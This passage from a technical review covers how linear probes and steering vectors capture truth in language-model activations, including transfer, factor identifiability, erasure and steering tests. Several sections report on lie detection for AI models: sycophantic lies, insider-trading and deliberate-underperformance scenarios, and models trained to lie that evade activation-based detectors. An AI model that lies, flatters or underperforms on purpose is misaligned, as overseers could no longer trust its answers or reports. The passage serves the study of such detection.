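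In the experiments above, the model only reads a statement. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the three simplest kinds of city statement, the probes trained with this added text were almost at right angles to those trained on the statements alone. Different wordings of the request gave similar directions.

Control experiments help identify which part of the prompt changes the direction. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Removing "Answer" but keeping the question gave directions close to the original ones, so the question alone doesn't cause the change. When "Answer:" was kept and the question was replaced with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright.", the direction still changed, but less.

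The full instruction improved some transfers, but the nonsense version did not. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average AUROC of the one-operation probe on simple city statements rose from 0.96 to 1.00. The two-operation probe, which had transferred poorly, reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, transfer improved mainly from counting tasks to simple city statements. Transfer to the harder tasks remained low in all four models.

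It isn't clear that these probes isolate truth any better. After "Answer:", the model is about to write a judgment such as "Yes" or "No", so the activation likely contains information about that word. On simple facts, the model's judgment and the truth nearly always agree, so a probe could track either. Instructed probes may transfer better because all the tasks now share an answer format.

### Transfer between kinds of lie

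To detect lies, a probe must transfer between situations as well as topics. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well among five types of truth but poorly to and from sycophantic lies.

Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from open models, allows similar comparisons on a larger scale. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used it to test small neural-network probes on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial, while more data and larger probes helped modestly. On kinds of lie absent from the training data, access to additional layers did not always help, but larger probes still did. Goyal and colleagues also note that existing detectors consistently fail on some kinds of lie in the collection, especially when the conversation alone doesn't reveal the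 lie.

*Did you lie?* tests lie detectors on 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning gives evidence that they believe what they deny. Detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but every detector based on activations or token probabilities became much less accurate when the lying came from training. A prompt that asks for lies may leave its own traces in the activations, which would help a detector only when the lying is prompted.

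Even perfect transfer between datasets may reflect such traces. *Rift* (2026) trains probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's lies about geography, science or history and tests them on the other two subjects. All six AUROCs were 1.000, but the paper warns that the probe may have learned a surface structure that the three datasets share. The AUROC from geography to science was at least 0.965 at every layer, which supports this warning because a small model is unlikely to have looked up a scientific fact in its earliest layers.

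### Separating the causes of failure

The studies rule out different explanations for poor transfer:

| Possible cause | Evidence against it | Where it remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset contains supplied statements and the other the model's own answers | Orgad and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues used only the model's answers, and Poulis and colleagues used only supplied statements | Comparisons between these studies |
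| The layer or token is unsuitable | Poulis and colleagues tested every layer, and Azizian and colleagues tested two layers and two tokens | The negation tests by Bao and colleagues, with one layer per model |
| The model doesn't know the answer | Levinstein and Herrmann and Bao and colleagues negated facts that the probes could classify in affirmative form | Arithmetic with three operations, where even the task's own probe is weak |
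| A correlate of truth changes sign | No study excludes it in general | Negation, where it is the likeliest cause, and Orgad and colleagues' matrix, whose scoring hides reversals |
| The noise differs between tasks | No study excludes it | Azizian and colleagues' cosine, sparsity and span tests |
| Truth has different loading vectors | No study excludes it | Transfer between general knowledge, biology and mathematics |

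Bao and colleagues trained probes on supplied statements, and the probes still worked on answers that the model had generated for TriviaQA. When this kind of transfer fails, the difference between supplied statements and generated answers affects how to interpret the failure. A researcher's false statement may contradict something the model represents accurately, but a model's own mistake often reflects a gap in its knowledge. A probe for the model's mistakes may therefore detect uncertainty, even if the model also has a direction for truth.

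A transfer matrix can't separate the last three causes, however many datasets it includes. By the bias formula, the difference in means can vary between tasks because truth's loading vector changes or because its correlations do, and a readout also depends on noise. To show that truth's loading vector differs between tasks, researchers would have to measure probability and the other main correlates in every task, estimate truth's vector with those held fixed, and find that it still differs, which none of these transfer studies did.

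## One shared direction or several specific ones

Probes that transfer between some datasets and fail on others could reflect one truth direction mixed with different correlates, separate directions for separate subjects, or both. In their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, Ying and colleagues propose that some directions in activation space separate true from false statements in every domain, some in a few domains, and others in only one. A probe trained on one domain may combine several of these directions, so poor transfer doesn't rule out a general direction, and good transfer doesn't rule out domain-specific ones.

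### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth:

| Kind | A true example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

They had about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds and 4,000 ethical judgments. They trained their probes on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, using the average activation over the tokens of each statement. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain, and probes transferred well among the five kinds. The definitional probe, for example, reached 0.99 on empirical statements. The probes transferred less consistently to lies told in role-play, insider-trading and deliberate-underperformance scenarios,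 and performed close to chance on sycophantic lies. A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

Part of the good transfer may come from probes treating negation as evidence of falsehood. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the true statements for the first four kinds and then turned them into false ones, sometimes by adding "not" or "no", so negation is probably more common in the false statements of all four. Marks and Tegmark's datasets avoid this imbalance because their negated statements are as often true as false. Negation can't explain all of the transfer, since many of the false statements change a number or a name instead. The ethical judgments are also a useful check, because "This is not wrong" can be either true or false.

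### Why ordinary angles mislead

The covariance-weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues used to compare two probes *u* and *v* is

cos_Σ(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*u*ᵀΣ*u* · *v*ᵀΣ*v*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test dataset. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on that dataset, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations. The weighted cosine is therefore just the correlation between the two sets of scores. The ordinary cosine has the identity matrix in place of Σ, so it counts every dimension equally, including those in which activations hardly vary.

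For example, suppose activations have a variance of 1 in one dimension and 0.0001 in another, with no correlation between the two. The readouts (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But their scores have a correlation of 0.995, because the second dimension barely affects them. Similarly, in Llama-3.3-70B, the ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, even those with excellent transfer.

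*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) explains why the weighted cosine tracks AUROC so closely. Let *s* be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false items, divided by the standard deviation of scores within each group. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is N(*s*/√2), as in the previous section. If the labels are also balanced and *v* is the best linear classifier for the test dataset, the weighted cosine between *u* and *v* is approximately *s*/√(4 + *s*²).

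| *s* | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both quantities level off as *s* grows, so a plot of one against the other is nearly a straight line. This approximation requires *v* itself to separate the groups widely. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte report separations of at least 22 standard deviations. These are surely inflated, because they estimated them from at most about 2,000 items in thousands of dimensions, but even with a separation of 4 standard deviations, the slope at the line's centre would be only 11 percent lower.

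The weighted cosine accounted for 98 percent of the variation in transfer in the original data, and for more than 93 percent when Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tried other layers, two smaller models, and tasks unrelated to truth. On a mixture of standard language tasks, such as classifying sentiment and topic, the ordinary cosine accounted for only 6 percent. The weighted cosine accounted for less of the variation, 79 percent, when they used a difference in means as the reference probe, since a difference in means is generally not the best classifier.

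Because the relationship holds for any yes-or-no label, the 98 percent figure is not evidence for the spectrum hypothesis. It would be just as high whether truth had one loading vector or twenty. The weighted cosine also can't be used to predict whether a probe will detect a new kind of lie, since computing it requires a second probe trained on labelled examples of that lie.

### Models with general and specific factors

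The bifactor model, which Holzinger and Swineford introduced in psychology in 1937, has most of the structure that the spectrum hypothesis requires. In this model, a general factor affects every test item, and each specific factor affects one group of items. In a reading test, for example, general reading ability affects all the answers, while familiarity with the subject of one passage affects only the questions about that passage. The model has no equivalent of the directions that only a few domains share.

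Fang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Identifiability of Bifactor Models*, prove when data determine the loadings in such a model, given that the researcher knows which items belong to which group:

- If all the factors are uncorrelated, it is enough that each specific factor affects at least three items and the general factor affects items in at least three groups. Two groups can also suffice under a stricter condition.
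- If the specific factors may correlate with one another, it is enough that each affects at least three items and that, in at least three groups, the general and specific loadings are not proportional.
- If the general factor may correlate with the specific ones, the loadings are never identified, however many items there are.

The last case applies to truth. Let *t* be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A chemistry-specific truth factor equals *t* for chemistry statements and 0 for all others, so it correlates with *t* by construction. With five equally common domains, the correlation is 0.45.

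The ambiguity is easy to see in the differences in means. Let δ*_d* be the difference for domain *d*, and write

δ*_d* = *g* + *s_d*

where *g* is a general direction and *s_d* is specific to the domain. Unlimited labelled data determine every δ*_d*. But we can add any vector to *g* and subtract it from every *s_d* without changing a single δ*_d*, so the data leave *g* completely free. Bürger and colleagues' general and polarity-sensitive directions are a case with two domains, affirmative and negated statements, where they chose *g* as the average.

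One way to fix *g* is to require the specific parts to average to zero, which makes *g* the average of the δ*_d*. But *g* then depends on which domains the researcher includes, and it can be nonzero even if the domains have nothing in common. For example, if two domains have δ₁ = (1, 0) and δ₂ = (0, 1), then *g* = (0.5, 0.5).

Another rule requires the general direction to be at right angles to the specific ones. *One-step group factor analysis via penalized least squares* (2026) uses a condition of this kind to separate global factors from local ones. This condition also gives (0.5, 0.5) in the two-domain example. The method's conditions also exclude local factors that some pairs of groups share, which would rule out the intermediate directions in the spectrum hypothesis.

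A stricter rule also requires the specific parts to be at right angles to one another. The dot product of any two δ*_d* must then equal the squared length of *g*, which researchers could check with three or more domains. In the two-domain example the dot product is zero, so this rule correctly gives no general direction. Under this rule, averaging over more domains also gives a closer estimate of *g*, because the specific parts gradually cancel.

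A good fit would not show that any of these rules is correct. Fang and colleagues note that bifactor models tend to fit better than rival models, whatever process produced the data.

### Joint training and held-out domains

Ying and colleagues define a direction as domain-general if it separates true from false statements in every domain. Their jointly trained probe meets this definition, and they take its success as proof that such directions exist. However, a probe can meet the definition even when the domains share no factor. A readout *w* that responds equally to truth in every domain must satisfy *w* · δ*_d* = 1 for each domain. Ten domains give ten equations, while *w* has 8,192 weights, so a solution always exists if the δ*_d* are linearly independent. In the two-domain example, the solution is (1, 1), even though the domains share nothing.

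How well such a readout works depends on the noise. Suppose the differences in means for ten domains are orthogonal and equal in length, and the noise is the same in every direction. The best readout that responds equally in all ten domains is then the sum of the ten directions. In each domain, its separation is 1/√10 that of the domain's own probe.

| Separation *s* of a domain's own probe | Its AUROC | AUROC of the joint probe |
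|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A joint probe can therefore be almost perfect without any shared factor if the two classes are already well separated within each domain. Near-perfect AUROCs don't measure how large that separation is, so we can't use them to determine whether the joint probe needed a shared factor. Joint training may also reduce performance by less than in the table. If activations barely vary along the sycophancy direction in factual text, adding that direction to a factual probe doesn't harm its performance there. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be superpositions of domain-specific ones.

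Testing a joint probe on a domain left out of its training is more informative. If the domains shared nothing, the sum of ten specific directions would be at a right angle to the eleventh domain's difference in means, and the AUROC would be 0.5. Suppose instead that *g* is 3 noise standard deviations long and each specific part is 9, all at right angles. A difference-in-means probe then does better on a new domain as the number of training domains grows:

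| Training domains | AUROC on a new domain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.93 |
| Unlimited | 0.98 |

*The Confidence Manifold* reports a similar improvement on question-answering datasets left out of training. Training a probe jointly, rather than only on TruthfulQA, raised the average AUROC from 0.660 to 0.905 in Qwen2-7B and from 0.394 to 0.806 in Mistral-7B. It made no real difference in the smallest GPT-2 model (0.500 to 0.503).

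This is good evidence that the datasets share something in the newer models. The shared factor could still be plausibility, or a common format like the one that may explain the perfect transfer in *Rift*. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe only on new examples from the domains it was trained on, so their result is weaker evidence of a shared factor.

### Why many probes can come from one factor

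Ying and colleagues also searched for general and specific directions by removing them one at a time. They adapted iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, projects the activations onto the space at right angles to the probe's weights, and trains another probe on what remains. Their version, Stratified INLP, does this first with all domains together, then with groups of domains, and finally with each domain separately.

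The first stage gave five general directions at right angles to one another. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the others were also accurate across domains. After removing the general and group directions (14 according to the main text, 21 or 22 according to the appendix), Ying and colleagues found further directions that each worked in one domain and were generally close to chance in the others.

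Five orthogonal probes do not imply five factors, because INLP removes a readout vector and the loading vector generally points elsewhere. Suppose that truth is the only factor, with loading vector (1, 1, 1), and that the three dimensions have independent noise with variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The best readout relies mostly on the first dimension, which is the least noisy. Projecting it out leaves most of truth's effect on the other two. INLP then finds three orthogonal probes:

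| Probe | Approximate weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0.10, 0.01) | 1.00 |
| Second | (−0.10, 1, 0.11) | 1.00 |
| Third | (0, −0.11, 1) | 0.90 |

If we project out the loading vector (1, 1, 1) instead, true and false statements have the same average activation, and every linear probe falls to chance accuracy after this one projection.

Follow-up experiments on contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method from the section on sentiment and agreement, found both effects in UnifiedQA. Accuracy fell only slightly across 20 CCS probes trained in turn, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones, and removing the first probe's direction lowered it from 92 to 91 percent. At least 20 orthogonal directions therefore separated correct from incorrect answers. But removing the difference-in-means direction reduced both CCS and supervised probes to about 50 percent accuracy, which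 means it removed all the linear information about correctness.

The second result doesn't show that UnifiedQA has a single truth factor, because removing the difference in means always makes the two averages equal, however many factors there are. *The Confidence Manifold* makes the same point about its own erasure experiments, which reduced probes to chance in five models. Removing one direction is enough to do this for any yes-or-no label, so the result can't distinguish a one-dimensional signal from an eight-dimensional one.

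The same paper found that probes on TruthfulQA worked best in subspaces of two to eight dimensions, chosen for their covariance with the labels. The number of dimensions isn't a count of truth factors either, because the first dimension chosen this way is the difference in means, and further dimensions can help a probe cancel noise even when truth has only one loading vector.

The domain-specific directions from Stratified INLP are also weaker evidence than they seem. Even if truth had the same loading vector in every domain, a leftover direction could work in chemistry and fail in fiction because activations are noisier along it in fiction. Ying and colleagues measured accuracy instead of AUROC, so a misplaced cutoff could cause the same failure.

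### Erasing truth in one domain

A second set of experiments in Ying and colleagues avoids this problem. It uses LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which removes all linear information about a label while changing the activations as little as possible. For a true-or-false label, LEACE reads the activation with the best linear readout *w* and subtracts the result along the difference in means δ:

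*h* − δ · [*w* · (*h* − μ)] / (*w* · δ)

It therefore removes the direction in which truth moves activations, whereas INLP removes the direction of the readout.

Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase truth in one domain at a time and then retrained probes on every domain. Probes for the erased domain fell to chance, but probes for the other domains still separated true from false statements almost perfectly. If the difference between the average activations for true and false statements lay along the same line in every domain, erasing it in one would have removed it from all of them, and every probe would have failed regardless of the noise. Sampling error in the erased direction would leave some information behind, though probably not enough for near-perfect probes. The truth subspace for these domains therefore very likely has more than one dimension.

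One truth factor and one imperfect correlate could also produce differences in means that aren't parallel, but they can't explain how well the retrained probes worked. Suppose truth *t* and probability *p* have fixed loading vectors and correlation *r* in the erased domain. After erasure, any readout free of other features gives a multiple of *p* − *rt*, so it can no longer separate truth from probability. If the correlation is 0.4 in the erased domain and 0.8 in another, and *p* is normally distributed among true and among false statements, the best AUROC in the second domain is only 0.83.

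A probe can be near-perfect only if something else tracks truth almost exactly within each domain. This could be another truth-like factor, many weak correlates that a probe can average, or a trace of how Gemini-3-Pro wrote the false statements. The erasure result is the best evidence in this work that there are several factors, but it doesn't establish that all of them represent truth.

The retrained probes transferred to some domains but not others. To explain the pattern, Ying and colleagues fitted a model that divides activation space into subspaces, each belonging to a particular set of domains. The model assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains, and little to fully general or fully specific directions.

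The model assumes that erasing truth in one domain destroys every direction that the domain shares with others. LEACE removes only one dimension for each true-or-false label, so the assumption fails if domains share a plane. For example, suppose the differences in means between true and false statements in three domains are (1, 0.8), (1, 0.4) and (1, 0), all in the same plane. If we erase the middle one, true and false statements in the other two still differ along the remaining dimension, in opposite directions. The model would attribute this difference to subspaces that exclude the middle domain, although no such subspaces exist. The partly shared directions it finds may therefore be an artefact of this assumption.

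### Dimensions and what the model knows

Vicidomini proposes that the number of truth dimensions depends on what the model knows. At layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini compared the dominant direction of the paired differences, a single axis, with a trained linear probe:

| Sentence pairs | Single axis (AUROC) | Trained probe (AUROC) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
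| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

CounterFact contains many obscure facts, such as the mother tongue of a minor historical figure, and Qwen2.5-1.5B completed only 32 percent of a sample correctly. Vicidomini infers that the model represents truth mostly along one direction for facts it has learned and along several for facts it hasn't.

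The gap shows only that the dominant direction of the differences is not the best readout. It doesn't measure whether there is one shared direction or several specific ones, because a linear probe also reads a single direction. The first section's example with truth and sentiment has only one truth factor, but it still has a gap of 0.125, because reading along truth's loading vector gives an AUROC of 0.875 and the best readout gives 1.

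The link with knowledge is also weak. The gaps in the first two rows differ by 0.011, and Vicidomini puts the sampling error of one AUROC from 250 pairs at about 0.022. Vicidomini also states that the gap shrinks within each model family as knowledge grows. This holds for the two Llama 3.2 models but not for Gemma or Granite:

| Model | CounterFact facts completed correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.141 |
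| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.118 |
| Gemma-2-2b, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2b, base | 36% | 0.098 |
| Granite-1b | 26% | 0.144 |
| Granite-3b | 34% | 0.150 |

The much larger gap on mixed data suggests that different material has different truth directions. Vicidomini examined this by fitting a separate axis to each of 33 relations in CounterFact, such as citizenship and manufacturer, in 14 models with up to about three billion parameters. The matrix of cosines between these axes has one dominant component, with the second-largest eigenvalue only 8 to 37 percent of the largest, as one would expect if the relations largely share a direction.

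The parts specific to each relation are not negligible, though. In 2 to 31 percent of triples of relations, depending on the model, the product of the three cosines between their axes was negative, compared with about 50 percent for randomly chosen axes. Reversing an axis doesn't change that product, so when it is negative, no choice of signs makes all three angles acute.

These differences between relations are mostly reproducible. Among relations that a model could classify with an AUROC above 0.6, the patterns of cosines from two samples of sentences had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.92. Patterns from different models also agreed, with an average correlation of 0.80 after correction for sampling noise. The measurement depends on whether the model knows the facts being tested. In OLMo-2-1B, only 13 relations passed the threshold, and including the others lowered the correlation between samples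 from 0.905 to 0.586. An axis fitted to facts that the model doesn't know is mostly noise and could easily be mistaken for an extra dimension of truth.

An earlier version of the analysis used eight relations and slightly different sentences. In a Qwen model, the dominant direction across all eight relations had a cosine of 0.99 with the axis for one of them, the continent a place belongs to. That axis pointed the opposite way from the axes for languages, so using the dominant direction as a general truth axis would have tended to rank false statements about languages above true ones.

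## Whether changing activations singles out a direction

A causal test can narrow down the directions that separate true from false statements by keeping only those along which changing the activations alters the model's own judgments. Cosines and probe accuracies can't do this because they describe the activations, not how the model uses them. A probe can succeed by detecting a feature that no later layer uses, and pushing activations along that feature's direction should change nothing. If pushing along a direction turns the model's "false" into "true", that direction must at least be connected to the output. However, many directions can pass this test, including directions for properties that the model merely treats as evidence of truth.

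### What a steering test measures

The usual intervention is called steering. Researchers add a multiple α of a vector *v* to an activation *h* at one layer, let the later layers run as usual, and compare the new output with the original. Suppose that a prompt asks the model to label a statement, and let *L* be the log probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For a small push,

*L*(*h* + α*v*) ≈ *L*(*h*) + α(*g* · *v*)

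where the gradient *g* lists how much *L* changes per unit change in each number of the activation. In effect, *g* is the model's own readout vector for this judgment.

Many vectors have the same effect on *L*. In the first section's example, truth has loading vector (1, 0), sentiment has (1, 1), and the weights (1, −1) recover truth. If the model uses those weights, adding (1, 0) raises *L* by 1. So does adding (3, 2), which is truth's loading vector plus twice sentiment's, or (0, −1), which is at a right angle to truth's. The vector with the largest effect for its length is the readout (1, −1).

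Half of all directions raise *L* at least slightly, but a large effect is informative because a random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to *g*. In *The Confidence Manifold*, adding a probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's activations lowered the error rate on TruthfulQA from 56 to 52 percent, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61 percent. Random and orthogonal vectors changed the rate by less than one percentage point. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), however, vectors orthogonal to the probe's direction also changed a non-negligible share of yes-or-no answers, though always fewer than the probe's direction did.

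### Marks and Tegmark's interventions

To find which activations affect a model's answer, Marks and Tegmark first asked LLaMA-2-13B to label the claim that Chicago is in Canada as true or false, and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from a prompt about Toronto. Three groups of activations affected the answer: one at the city's name, one at the end of the statement, and one that already encoded the model's prediction. They chose the group at the end of the statement for steering.

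They took directions from one dataset and tested them on another, Spanish–English translations. Each prompt gave two labelled translations and asked the model to label a third. Let *D*ₜ and *D*ₓ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for true and false statements, and let *D*ₓ\* be the average for false statements after adding the vector. The normalised indirect effect is

NIE = (*D*ₓ\* − *D*ₓ) / (*D*ₜ − *D*ₓ)

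An NIE of 0 means that adding the vector had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means that the model labeled false statements as true as confidently as it did true ones. For example, if the average is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, an NIE of 0.77 raises the average for false statements to about 0.32. The same formula with true and false exchanged measures the effect of subtracting the vector from the activations for true statements.

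| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
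| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Likely" | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| "Likely" | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In LLaMA-2-13B, shifting activations along the direction that difference in means found for cities had about six times the effect on false statements as using the logistic regression direction (0.77 against 0.13), although the two directions classified translations about equally well. Marks and Tegmark concluded that difference in means finds directions with a greater causal role. In the 70B model, the two methods had similar effects.

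Part of the gap in the smaller model probably comes from the length of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement's activation would give the same probe score as the average true statement. The scaled vector is δ itself for the difference in means δ, and the projection of δ onto *w* for a logistic regression with weights *w*. The projection is shorter than δ unless the two directions coincide. At an angle of 66 degrees, for example, it is about 41 percent as long. If only movement along δ matters, adding the projection has about 17 percent of the effect of adding δ, which is roughly the ratio of 0.13 to 0.77.

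Length may also explain a result that surprised Marks and Tegmark. In the 13B model, adding "smaller than" sentences to the training data made the probe more accurate on translations but reduced its NIE from 0.71 to 0.26. The two kinds of sentence have opposite truth directions in that model, as described earlier, so averaging their differences in means produces a short vector. In the 70B model, where the directions agree, the NIE hardly changed.

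The "likely" direction is the most awkward result for the causal criterion. It comes from the control dataset of probable and improbable endings, and it classified truth poorly. Yet its NIE on false statements was 0.70, close to the 0.77 for cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the strong correlation between truth and probability in the translations may be responsible, but they leave the question open. That correlation is a property of the sentences, so it would matter here only if the model treats plausibility as evidence of truth. Alternatively, the "likely" vector may be long, so that even a small cosine with *g* produces a large effect. Under either explanation, a direction can change the model's judgments of truth without representing truth.

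### Why good probes can steer badly

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made a fairer comparison by limiting how much each push disturbs unrelated predictions. They studied LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using a family of directions

*w*(λ) ∝ (*S* + λ*I*)⁻¹δ

where *S* is the covariance matrix within the true and false groups and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the linear discriminant, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. For each direction, they chose the strength that changed next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount.

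Sadeghi and Becker found that steering with the best truthfulness probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as steering with the difference in means, δ. For both truthfulness and sentiment, directions closer to δ had larger effects at nearly all the layers they tested. They could predict the shape of these results fairly well by assuming that only the component of a push along δ matters. The probes had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with δ, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them to be just 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as pushes along δ.

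This does not make the difference in means the only correct steering direction. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same prompt format for probing and steering in Gemma, a direction close to the best probe had 1.3 times the effect of the difference in means. For small pushes, the side effect is proportional to α²(*v*ᵀ*Fv*), where the matrix *F* measures how sensitive predictions on the neutral text are to each direction. The most effective vector for a given side effect therefore points along *F*⁻¹*g*, which changes with the neutral text. If only the vector's length is limited, the most effective vector points along *g*. A researcher has to choose what to limit, such as the vector's length or its side effect on a particular neutral text, before one direction can be the best.

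Some directions carry information about correctness, but changing activations along them doesn't reliably improve a model's answers. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on arithmetic puzzles that require searching and backtracking. By the end of a solution, linear probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. But none of the directions from probes, differences in means or direct optimisation consistently improved the model's reasoning. The model may still use this information, for example to decide when to backtrack. The interventions could fail even so, because a signal that the search is going well doesn't contain the next step.

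A null result can also come from the design of the test. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a linear readout recovered truth perfectly, but steering along its direction had no measurable effect. The model gave no truthful answers in the relevant condition before steering, so the test could detect only an increase in truthful answers.

### A proof that steering vectors are not unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can never single out one steering vector. They call two vectors equivalent if adding either one gives the same outputs for every prompt and every strength. They make three assumptions:

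- The model's output changes smoothly enough with the activation for a linear approximation.
- The prompts are varied enough that different values of a trait, such as truthfulness, produce different activations.
- At least some pushes change the output.

For a small push, the change in all the output scores is approximately α*Jv*. The matrix *J*, called the Jacobian, has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each activation dimension. Its null space contains every vector *n* with *Jn* = 0. For any such *n* and any number β,

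*J*(*v* + β*n*) = *Jv* + β*Jn* = *Jv*

so *v* and *v* + β*n* have the same effect in the linear approximation. If the null space contains any vector other than zero, infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent.

The algebra is correct, but whether such vectors exist is less clear. A model typically has about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 activation dimensions, so *J* has enough rows to have no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect one because outputs vary mostly along a small number of dimensions, but that implies only that many directions have small effects, not that any have no effect. The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector in the null space for one prompt may affect the output for another. Some architectures do have directions with exactly no effect. GPT-2, unlike Llama models, subtracts the average of an activation's numbers before each component uses it, so adding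 the same constant to every number doesn't change the output.

A second argument in the paper relies on being able to rewrite a model in different coordinates without changing its outputs, as discussed in the section on factor analysis. This argument relates vectors in one version of the model to vectors in another, but it does not show that two vectors have the same effect in one fixed model.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with steering vectors for formality, politeness and humour. They added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector, keeping the total length about the same, and scored the generated text by its wording and style. Scores with and without the random vector differed by an average of 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama, which is negligible. But adding a perpendicular vector always increases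 the total length, so the length stays about the same only if the added vector is short or both vectors are rescaled. A short vector would probably make little difference.

They also steered with the orthogonal vectors alone, which were 96 to 102 percent as effective as the original vector. The null-space theory cannot explain this, because a vector in the null space should have no effect by itself. Random vectors are equally likely to point in opposite directions, so their average effect should be near zero for small pushes. Most likely, neither kind of vector changed the scores much. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the theory, and the controls in *The Confidence Manifold* show that a truth-related direction and a random one are not generally interchangeable.

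Venkatesh and Kurapath list four conditions that could restore uniqueness:

| Condition | Difficulty for truth |
|---|---|
| The underlying traits are independent and non-Gaussian | Truth is correlated with probability and agreement |
| The true steering vector has few non-zero entries | Individual numbers in the residual stream are mostly not meaningful |
| The trait keeps the same effect in several contexts while its correlates change | Some correlates, such as common belief, accompany truth in almost every dataset |
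| The vectors at successive layers are related by known maps | A null-space vector can satisfy the same relation, since the maps carry it forward too |

Even if the proof's conclusion holds exactly, the model could still use a single truth direction, because equivalent vectors may share the only component that affects the output. Suppose the output depends on the first of two activation dimensions and ignores the second. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) are 79 degrees apart but have the same effect, because both move the first dimension by 1. More generally, all vectors equivalent to *v* have the same component orthogonal to the null space, and that component is unique once we fix the coordinates. A low cosine between two successful steering vectors is therefore poor evidence that a model has two mechanisms for judging truth.

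Measuring only the difference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" creates a larger ambiguity, because it cannot distinguish between vectors with the same *g* · *v*. Pushing activations towards truth and pushing them towards plausibility may have the same effect on this difference but different effects on the rest of the output. Recording more outputs can distinguish between those two changes, but not between two vectors that differ only by a null-space vector.

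### Cones of truth directions

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for several directions that all control a model's judgments. A cone contains every sum λ₁*v*₁ + … + λₖ*v*ₖ in which the weights λ are not negative and at least one is positive. Here the vectors *v* have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Yu and colleagues trained these vectors so that:

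1. Adding the vector to the activations for a false statement makes the model answer "Yes".
2. Removing the component along the vector from the activations for a true statement makes the model answer "No".
3. The intervention hardly changes the model's replies to unrelated instructions.

They then drew 64 random combinations from each cone and measured the answer switching rate, the percentage of the model's initially correct answers that become wrong after the removal.

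| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

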